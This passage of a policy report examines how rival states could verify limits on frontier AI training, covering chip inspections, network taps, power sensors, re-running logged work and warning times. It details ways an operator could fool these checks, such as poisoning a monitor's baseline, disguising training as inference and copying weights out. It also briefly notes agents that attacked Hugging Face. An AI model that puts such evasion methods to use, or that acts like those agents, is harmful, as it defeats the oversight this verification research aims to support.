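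Inspectors can expose a forbidden run by finding a single chip that took part in it, so large runs, which use many chips, are easy to catch. For an operator with 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculates that 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, would take more than 24,000 inspections. Shavit also estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million fast AI chips would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as that estimate assumed, so the job would take roughly twice as many inspectors, other things being equal.

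Shavit acknowledged gaps in the plan. Firmware can't reliably distinguish model training from climate simulation, so some chips would need exemptions. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat those features, so the plan needs inspectors as well as firmware.

Later authors have mostly added other ways to do the same job. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own. It must confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that the declared work obeys the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. A rival that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks.

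### Counting chips and watching the doors

To start a chip registry, the operator declares every chip and its location. Inspectors visit a random sample and compare the serial numbers with the declaration. Between visits, cameras in tamper-evident housings record the racks and exits so nobody can remove chips unnoticed. A new chip's record can run from the factory until the chip is destroyed, which gives a chain of custody.

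From all this, the inspector learns how many chips an operator has, what type they are, and where they are, without seeing any code or weights. A list of sites could help an attacker choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The inspector has to trust that the list of chips is complete. A complete list is plausible for new chips because so few factories can make them, although American officials would need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan. Older chips are the problem, because a million or so might stay unaccounted for even if the registry of declared chips were perfect.

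Chips might also report their location remotely. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, several servers around the world send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that timed it. The operator reveals only a rough location and lets nobody into the building. But if the operator extracts the chip's secret signing key, another device can answer in its place.

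Other fields already use inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no state has used this right, so even a strong formal right may not help much in a crisis. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and five include cameras.

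An inspector visiting a running data centre sees racks, cables and lights, which look the same whether the chips are training a model or running one to answer questions.

### Signed statements from the chips

The chips themselves could supply evidence about the computations they run. A chip with secure boot runs only system software that carries an approved signature. If the chip also holds a private key, that software can sign a certificate linking a particular model to the code and data that produced it, or a particular answer to the model that produced it.

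A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties who distrust each other use the same program. Both examine the program first, then give it encrypted data. The chip decrypts the data in a protected area and releases only the result. An American inspector could test a Chinese model for hacking skill and learn only whether it passed or failed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this sort of confidential evaluation with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined.

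Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because it records the computation directly. But both sides would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Washington would have to believe a certificate from a Huawei chip, and Beijing one from an Nvidia chip. The record so far gives little reason for that trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Those companies were defending against ordinary attackers, whereas here the attacker might be a state that owns the chip and can take it apart.

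Flaws in the silicon can't be fixed by an update. At $30,000 a chip, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that, without a major effort, operators will be able to get around these features, especially the more complex ones.

### Taps on the network

A tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose placing taps between servers, or even between individual chips, and recording a random sample of the traffic. Secured computers would then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. To cover every link between chips, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips are easier to add but miss more of the traffic.

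*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a device in an easier place, on the cables that leave the data centre. The device computes a hash of each message and sends only the hash to the inspector, while the operator stores the message. The inspector can later pick any hash and demand the original message, which goes to a secure facility for checking. The device also rewrites technical fields in each message and evens out the timing, since an operator could otherwise use either to smuggle out information.

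Here, neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. A passive glass splitter on the inspector's cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can check that the inspector gets only correct hashes. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together.

But this tap only makes the results of hidden training hard to send out; it doesn't detect the training. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, which would fit on a single drive that an employee could carry, so the design also assumes guards or cameras around the building. The device exists only as a specification, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

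Another option is to limit traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with everything else. A thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes and would get through easily, while a training run that has to exchange terabytes at every step would not. The inspector needs physical access to confirm the limit but sees no code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment.

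### Sensors outside the chips

An inspector can also measure the electricity a chip uses, without any access to its software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. He fitted a program to recordings of the chip idling and running inference, with no examples of training. The program raised an alarm whenever the current stopped matching the pattern of the declared work.

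Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside ordinary inference. The monitor detected them all, usually about three seconds after training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. The test used a tiny model with 168 million weights on a single chip, and the disguises weren't tuned to beat this particular monitor.

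The monitor is most vulnerable during the first recording, because if an operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording "normal" work, the monitor will treat training as normal. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A test with openly declared training didn't reveal the problem, because the monitor still detected that training.

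Other experiments in 2026 trained a detector on examples of both training and inference. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp, who also measured a chip's current, identified training with 97% accuracy for types of model that were not in the detector's examples. One disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a test for each weight update raised it back to at least 98%. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes with a public set of 930 genuine and 680 disguised recordings, which other teams can use to try to beat such detectors.

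Nvidia chips also have built-in counters for such things as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine of them, read once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip. A more detailed profiling tool would make the work take at least 13 times as long. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with readings from nine types of chip, but only 43% against the best disguise. The counters also report through the operator's hardware, whereas an inspector can own the clamp on a cable.

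One meter at the edge of a site would be far simpler than 100,000 clamps. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a detector that follows the power rhythm of training and tested eight ways of hiding that rhythm. The only one that succeeded was varying the amount of work wildly from one step to the next. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93% to 267% more compute. So even an imperfect meter could make secret training slower and more expensive.

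A power reading contains no weights or code, but operators may still worry about leaks, because researchers have recovered details of neural networks from the magnetic fields of chips. Each side also has to believe that the sensor does nothing beyond taking the agreed readings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights. Under the treaty, the observed state may inspect the foreign aircraft beforehand or supply its own instead. For data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published sensor designs and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

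### Re-running a random sample of the work

Sensors can show that something looks wrong. Inspectors can check what an operator says its chips did by repeating some of the work. The operator first logs everything in small records and hands over a hash of each, which would reveal any later change to the record. The inspectors then choose records at random. For each one, the operator sends the model, the inputs and the claimed outputs to a secure computer cluster, which repeats the calculation and reports whether the result matches.

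Suppose the Inner Mongolia campus has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator divides this time into a million records of 72 chip-hours each, but it secretly uses some of the chips for reinforcement learning and invents inference records to account for those hours. DeepSeek says turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which would buy about 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Hiding that much training would take about 2,000 false records, or 0.2% of the campus's chip-hours for the month.

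If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Share of false records | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The inspector would need about 1,500 checks to catch the hidden R1-sized run with 95% probability. The number depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the site. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole campus for about 29 days, so almost every record would be false and the first check would probably expose it.

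This assumes that repeating a calculation always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks. Some errors are likely, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. An operator can exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also construct records that pass a partial re-run even though nobody did the full work.

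A bigger loophole is unrecorded work. If the operator says that 10,000 chips were switched off all month, the inspector has no job to repeat. The inspector instead needs power readings or cameras to confirm that those chips were idle, and a chip registry to know that they exist. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, which requires the declared jobs to add up to everything the chips could have done, within some margin of error.

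The secure cluster is also hard to arrange. Secret Chinese weights would enter it, so China must control what leaves. The inspectors must control the machines inside, or they can't trust the results. The cluster also has to be large enough for the work, since repeating 1,500 records of 72 chip-hours each would keep 1,000 chips busy for four and a half days. Inspectors could save time by repeating only a random part of each record.

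### Interviews and whistleblowers

Many people work on a large AI model and might notice a violation. The published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out many others, such as maintenance staff. An agreement could let inspectors interview employees and give employees a safe way to report violations.

Interviewing staff requires almost no equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employee who wants to talk doesn't attract attention by asking for one. Employees would also see some of their employer's declarations so they could spot false ones. Inspectors would ask only questions from an agreed list, to protect trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests modelling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants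 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests asylum for an informant's family.

An inspector who relies on an informant has to trust them and convince them that they can be protected. That could be hard to do with an engineer who may face a treason charge in wartime. A government could also limit a secret project to a few vetted people, and as AI takes over more of the research, the project will need fewer of them. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective this use of informants would be, which seems fair.

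Still, when a power sensor shows only that a chip is running inference, someone on the team knows what the answers are for.

### When training consists mostly of inference

How a model's answers are used matters more and more, because in reinforcement learning the model's attempts at tasks are inference too. A rough calculation shows that generating these attempts could take most of the chips' time in a training run. For a model with *N* weights, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2*N* FLOP, and learning from that token takes about 6*N*. But generation uses chips less efficiently, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chip has to keep fetching the weights from memory. Suppose the chips reach 5% of their top speed while generating and 40% while learning. Then generation takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time per token and learning takes 6 ÷ 0.4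 = 15, so generation uses 73% of the total. If the developer threw away half of the attempts before learning from the rest, that share would rise to 84%. The two speeds are assumptions and vary a lot in practice.

The developer can also generate attempts in one place and update the weights in another. In the Taiwan crisis, the Inner Mongolia campus could generate attempts all day while a smaller cluster in another province updated the weights. A power sensor at the campus would correctly indicate inference, and re-running the recorded computations would confirm that the campus had used the declared model on the declared inputs. Beijing's statement that no training was under way there could be true in a narrow sense.

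The 2026 detector tests leave this unresolved. Kimpson counts a stretch of current as training only if it contains at least one complete update of the weights, which a chip that only generates attempts never makes. The training he recorded was ordinary fine-tuning. Bandwidth limits wouldn't work well either, because the attempts are text and use little more bandwidth than answers to customers.

Some traces would remain. The campus would keep receiving new weights, perhaps every few minutes, while an ordinary serving site gets them when the company releases a new model. A tap could detect 2 terabytes arriving repeatedly. However, the developer might use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It would then need to send only the added numbers.

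The requests themselves would also look odd. For example, there might be thousands of attempts at the same programming problem, none of them made for a customer. To notice this, a person or program would have to read the requests, including those of real users. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using automatic classifiers to read all inference traffic and look for forbidden research. But it warns that users could disguise their requests, and that the method gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant chips.

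So an agreement that allows inference and bans training leaves a large gap. It would need to count the generated attempts as part of the training run, and inspectors would again have to ask what each answer was for. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the first stage of training and acknowledged that later agreements might have to cover post-training and inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the operator to switch the chips off where checks can't give enough assurance.

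### What is ready, and what has anyone tested?

| Method | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Yes, if the operator grants access | Agreed rules for access |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Yes | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Chip registry | Feasible for new chips | Owners and locations of many older chips |
| Signed statements from chips | Limited versions | Hardware that a state can't break |
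| Taps at the edge of a site | A published design | A working device |
| Taps between chips | No | Redesigned network hardware |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | A trial in a working AI data centre |
| Re-running declared work | Basic methods | A cluster both sides trust, and defences against faked records |

The three broadest studies largely agree on this ranking. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately, and expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work. They say the vast majority of the other methods need years of research. The main exception is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

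In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around all the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. They found that most of the problems they listed were getting little or no attention. Grants for one leading approach totaled $4.1 million in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100s.

In June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still classed checks on chip use as needing significant research, and whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as straightforward. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher wrote the 2026 paper and co-wrote the report with Thiergart. The 2026 paper also has a more demanding goal than the other two, which is to verify limits on research as well as on large training runs. It cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques in two leading models came from experiments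 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and sensors at large declared sites would not detect those experiments.

The evidence has changed most for power sensors. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying a chip's work from power readings would be difficult if a state was trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues considered simple classification too coarse to complete any of their four checks. Experiments on single chips have gone better than these assessments suggest, at least for ordinary training. But in those experiments, a researcher disguised the work using a list of methods, while a state would have experts working for months to find others.

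### What could inspectors add within days?

If Beijing made its offer on the sixth day of the crisis, American inspectors could be in Inner Mongolia by the eighth. They could count the chips and read the labels, which would remove one of the largest errors in the satellite estimates. They could interview engineers, presumably with Chinese officials in the room, and might learn something from a nervous or contradictory answer. They could also watch the racks to see whether anyone moved equipment.

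Agreed sensors and inspectors couldn't reconstruct what the chips had done over the past month. Hashes of past records are useful only if the operator hands them over before it knows which records the inspector will choose, and nobody has collected any hashes. The operator could produce logs on the day of the inspection, but it would have had time to invent them.

New sensors would have a similar problem. Kimpson's method needs a clean recording of normal work on the operator's own chips, and in this case the company under suspicion would supply it. If the campus was already training a model, the monitor would learn to treat training as normal, and the Americans might end up more confident but less well informed than before. A detector that inspectors had trained on their own chips would avoid this, but it might not work on Huawei's.

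Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment took months to prepare and helped both governments ratify, in 1990, a treaty they had signed in 1974. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a precedent and think verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, but they also warn that jointly built systems could contain hidden back doors. Engineers need time to look for these. If they haven't done so before the crisis, China would have to let unfamiliar American electronics into a building that the United States may be considering bombing.

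## Can a finding arrive before a decision has to be made?

In the Taiwan crisis, the president wants an answer about the Inner Mongolia campus within three days, a deadline set by politics. The rival's work sets another deadline, the day it has a finished model and a copy of it somewhere safe. To judge whether a warning could arrive before that day, one has to know how long the rival takes to go from clearing the land to copying the weights, and how long the observer takes to go from taking a picture to briefing a leader.

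### The rival's clock

Construction takes longest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing at the Texas campus to 31 May 2024 and the first building's full operation to around 26 September 2025, almost 16 months later. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most American markets, and an average wait of four years for power. The fastest builders are much faster. The investment firm BOND repeats xAI's claim that it turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Quartz (2026) reports a projection that Colossus 2 would take 12 months to reach a gigawatt.

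A state could build its data centre underground to protect it from missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced MAIM, estimates that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary site.

No state can build a large site from nothing during a crisis of a few weeks. A state could fill an existing building with chips, but even that has taken months. At Abilene, Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in the first building.

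Pre-training the largest models has usually taken about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but slightly less time. Developers have mostly used their extra chips to train bigger models, though they could have used them to finish sooner. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because the developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

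The length of post-training is harder to estimate because companies publish less about it. DeepSeek's cost and chip count for R1 imply that its post-training took about 12 days. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only six weeks after GPT-5.4. But a company can work on several models at once, so six weeks may not be how long either model took.

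Later stages may also use fewer chips. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that Microsoft pre-trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 chips and then halved the number for "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. An analyst who saw a site's power use fall might think the company had abandoned a model when it had only moved to the next stage.

### How long does a training run take?

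Analysts can estimate the length of a run from four numbers:

time = compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training. Suppose a rival wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 3. It has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%:

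5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

With five times as many chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

Both figures assume that the run never stops, which isn't realistic. MAI-Base-1 made progress 90% of the time, according to Lockwood, and lost 51 hours in total, which implies a run of about three weeks. If the run in the example also lost 10% of its time, it would take 161 days.

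The 29-day estimate is also optimistic because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The simplest way to use five times as many chips is to train the model on five times as many examples before each update of its weights. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard formula in which an update based on *B* examples makes *B* ÷ (*B* + *N*) of the progress of an ideal update, where *N* depends on the model and its data. If *B* initially equals *N*, using five times as many examples raises the progress per update from 50% to 83% of the ideal. The run then takes 87 days, three times the original estimate. If *B* is initially only a tenth of *N*, the run takes about 40 days.

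The length of a training run depends on the type of chip as well as the number. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were the chips that Epoch AI expects at Abilene, each would have about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. With 100,000 of them, the run in the example would take 57 days instead of 145.

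### The observer's clock

The observer first has to wait for a satellite image. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and high-resolution ones only sporadically. A government with its own satellites can do better.

Once a satellite has taken the picture, delivery is fast. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, reports that customers increasingly judge satellite companies on whether they can cut the time between a request and a battlefield decision from hours to minutes. ICEYE, which operates radar satellites, claims to process some images in under five minutes. Vantor (2026), another satellite company, says that moving a ground station 500 miles can change the delivery time by more than 20 minutes. Both companies are describing their own products. Armies pay for this speed to hit moving targets, and it matters little when the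 target of observation is a building that stays in place.

Getting a satellite to photograph the right place may be harder. BlackSky's *Beyond best effort* warns that in regions with high demand, providers often delay requests or never fulfil them. BlackSky sells guaranteed collection, so it has an interest in saying this. But in a crisis over Taiwan, military planners would want pictures of ports and airfields, and requests for pictures of a data centre in Inner Mongolia would have to compete with theirs.

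ICEYE also distinguishes the time to deliver an image from the time to reach a decision. After delivery, analysts have to compare the image with earlier ones, agencies may disagree about what it means, and someone has to brief the president. Governments don't publish how long these steps take for a data centre. The calculations below assume two days for analysis, three for disputes among agencies and one for briefing. Adding a three-day wait for a usable image brings the total to nine days. In October 1962, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba only two days after they were photographed, though missiles are easier to recognise than a training run.

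A power meter that both sides had agreed on would speed up the first steps. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes of readings were usually enough to catch a run if the operator wasn't hiding anything. When the operator disguised the run by varying the work strongly from one step to the next, the detector caught 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. Against a better version of this disguise, it caught 44% within an hour and 75% within six hours. Waiting more than a day would have helped very little, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't grow with time, so the detector would never have caught them.

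| Whose clock | Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Building a large site | 12–24 months | Dated images and documents; projections |
| Rival | Converting a factory | About 4 months | xAI's own figure |
| Rival | Pre-training | About 3 months | Epoch AI's data on four past models |
| Rival | Post-training | 12 days for R1; longer runs likely | Calculated from DeepSeek's figures; the rest assumed |
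| Rival | Copying the weights | Under half an hour | Calculated below |
| Observer | Waiting for an image | About 3 days | Reported interval for low-resolution images |
| Observer | Delivery and processing | Minutes to hours | Companies' claims |
| Observer | Analysis | 2 days | Assumed |
| Observer | Dispute among agencies | 3 days | Assumed |
| Observer | Briefing | 1 day | Assumed |
| Observer | Detection by an agreed meter | 5 minutes to a day, if at all | Simulated |

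Most of the rival's times are based on some evidence, but six of the observer's nine days are assumptions. Readers can substitute other numbers for those six.

### How much warning would a government get?

Warning time is what remains of the run when the finding reaches the leader:

warning time = length of the run − observer's delay

If a nine-day delay starts on the first day of a training run, the observer has 136 days left in a 145-day run but only 20 days left in a 29-day run.

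The Abilene campus shows how quickly warning time can shrink. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimates of the campus's computing capacity at five dates, and on the assumption that every chip is used for one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, without diminishing returns.

| Date | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Length of run | Warning after a 9-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127,000 | 114 days | 105 days |
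| December 2025 | 255,000 | 57 days | 48 days |
| May 2026 | 509,000 | 28 days | 19 days |
| September 2026 | 764,000 | 19 days | 10 days |
| November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 14 days | 5 days |

In just over a year, the warning time for a run of this size fell from more than three months to less than a week. Another five days of argument in Beijing would use up the rest. OpenAI would more likely use the extra capacity to train a larger model, as developers have done before, but a government in a hurry might prefer to finish training sooner.

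By the same calculation, a run at Huawei's Horinger campus, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, would take 179 days, with a warning time of 170 days. Washington would have far more time to react to a run at Horinger than Beijing would to one at Abilene. The country with more computing capacity gives its rival less warning, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

Smaller models leave even less time. Lee (December 2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or one about every 31 hours if it did them one after another. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours. Another model like GPT-4 would be unlikely to start a war, but better training methods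 keep reducing the compute needed for a model of any given strength.

Public observers sometimes take much longer than nine days. On 28 July 2026, Epoch AI could see that Abilene's Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but it couldn't confirm that any of them was operating. It learned from an Oracle earnings call on 10 September, 44 days later, that Buildings 5 and 6 were ready. The four buildings already in use could have completed the whole 28-day run in that time.

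In the Taiwan crisis, suppose the Inner Mongolia campus has the 100,000 chips from the example. If the company began a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the fourth day, when the halls heated up, it would need almost five months to finish, and the president's three-day deadline would be far too strict. But the company may have done the pre-training elsewhere and brought in a nearly finished model for post-training, which might take less than two weeks. The campus gives off heat either way, so analysts who don't know what stage the model has reached could misjudge the time remaining by a factor of ten, which is much more than the likely error in the chip count.

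### When is it too late to stop a run?

A rival that has finished training can protect its model by sending a copy elsewhere. Tech Buzz China examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights. Such a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

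Ten gigabits per second is a cautious assumption for a site of this kind. The network interfaces inside OpenAI's largest supercomputers run at 800 gigabits per second, and the same transfer would take 20 seconds at that speed. Links out of a building are usually slower than those inside it, though.

Once a copy has left, destroying the site no longer destroys the model. The rival can also send a copy before training ends. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so they can continue after a fault. To resume training, the new site also needs some numbers that the training program keeps for each weight. With these included, a trillion-weight checkpoint might be 14 terabytes, which would take about three hours to send over the 10-gigabit link.

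Suppose an attacker destroys the 100,000-chip campus on day 100 of the 145-day run, and the rival has another site the size of Horinger. Without a checkpoint, the rival has to start again, which takes 179 days. With a checkpoint from the night before, it needs only 55 days and finishes the model about 10 days later than planned. Both figures assume that the second site is free and that the training software works on its chips.

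For a rival without backups, the last useful moment to stop the run is just before the finished weights leave the site. An attack on a rival that sends out a checkpoint every night would erase at most a day's progress and mainly destroy chips. It would delay the model a lot only if the rival had no other large site.

A site can still be important after the model has been copied elsewhere. About 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a trillion-weight model, and a few more would let it run, so the rival could use one copy almost anywhere. But the rival would need a large site to run the many thousands of copies that might do AI research or search for software flaws around the clock. Destroying that site would reduce how much the rival could do with the model.

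Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, so that inspectors only have to monitor one place. A state that feared an attack would instead want to spread copies of the weights as widely as it safely could.

Waiting for the rival to announce its model doesn't help. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, and the rival might never announce a military model.

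### Which questions can a government answer during a crisis?

A government can use the time before a crisis to answer questions that take long to investigate. Large sites take so long to build that analysts often know about them years in advance. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus to open in January 2028. When analysts have seen only a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes the building needs another 150 days to start operating, or longer if it still has no cooling or power. A one-month error in such an estimate wouldn't matter to a five-year plan, but a crisis could be over in less than a month.

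A government can usually use satellites to tell within days whether a known site is running. If a meter is already in place, it can tell within hours whether the site is training. Without a meter, it must rely on someone inside the company who is already passing on information, because recruiting a new informant would probably take longer than the crisis lasts.

The hardest question to answer in time is whether this month's run succeeded, because even the developer may not know yet. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong. The developer has to test the model, and post-training may bring out abilities that weren't apparent in the base model. Even with a stolen training log, the president might not know whether the model could break into military networks.

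Changes in a site's activity can also mislead analysts. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some work in its research clusters. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then checked each workload before letting it resume. A foreign analyst who noticed the pause might have thought a run had finished or failed. In a crisis, a rival could also pause a run as a concession, let the other side confirm that the data halls had cooled, and restart from a checkpoint a week later.

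### Would rapid progress outrun any monitoring?

AI Frontiers argues that MAIM requires rivals to have time to see a breakthrough coming and act on it. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, that time could become too short. It cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a "fast takeoff" that lasts "minutes, hours, or days". Spies and inspectors could hardly deliver a reliable finding that quickly, and the nine-day observer could not.

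One reply is that even very rapid progress needs chips, and a rival can see large numbers of chips from above. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute a core determinant of what AI systems can do, and AI agents that do research need it too. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. An intelligence explosion would presumably take many more agents, and the state couldn't build a new site for them within days.

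But it might not need a new site. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $600 a day would rent about 12 chips around the clock. If 1,000 researchers at a laboratory each used that much, it would need about 12,500 chips, or roughly 1% of Abilene's capacity. The true number is probably lower, because public prices include a profit. Even ten times as many agents would fit into an eighth of the campus, and the campus would look the same from above. So a government that knows where the rival's chips are knows where rapid progress could happen, but may not notice when it starts.

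The reply also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year (range two to six). At that rate, a model that takes 145 days to train on 100,000 chips this year would take 48 days on the same chips next year, or 145 days on about 33,000. If AI-driven research raised the factor to ten, training would take about two weeks on 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a violation needs less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Baker and colleagues add that spreading development over many small sites would weaken monitoring of individual sites, though whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still help.

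Whether monitoring can keep up with AI progress depends on what the government is trying to find out. There is no evidence yet of a jump that takes minutes or days. At the nearly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, three months' worth of progress takes about six weeks, which is slow enough for satellites to track the construction and operation of large sites. A judgement about what the rival's best model can do goes out of date much sooner. If a company releases a better model every six weeks, a nine-day-old finding is already a fifth of the way to being obsolete, and testing the model would add to the delay.

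Monitoring the researchers might be faster than monitoring the buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including some for declared laboratories and others for covert projects. Without an agreement, a state would have to use spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A spy agency reading a laboratory's messages could learn of a breakthrough within minutes of the researchers discussing it. But if AI agents did most of the research overnight, the researchers, and therefore the spy agency, might not learn of it until the next morning.

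## Does knowing more about a rival's training make an attack more or less likely?

A finding about the Inner Mongolia campus that reaches the president in time could prevent an attack by showing that the campus is harmless, or it could give the president a reason to order one. Theorists have studied both effects since the 1950s, mostly in relation to armies and nuclear weapons. They generally expect better information to make war less likely, but there are exceptions, and a rapid shift in power caused by AI could be one.

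### Why would two rational governments fight?

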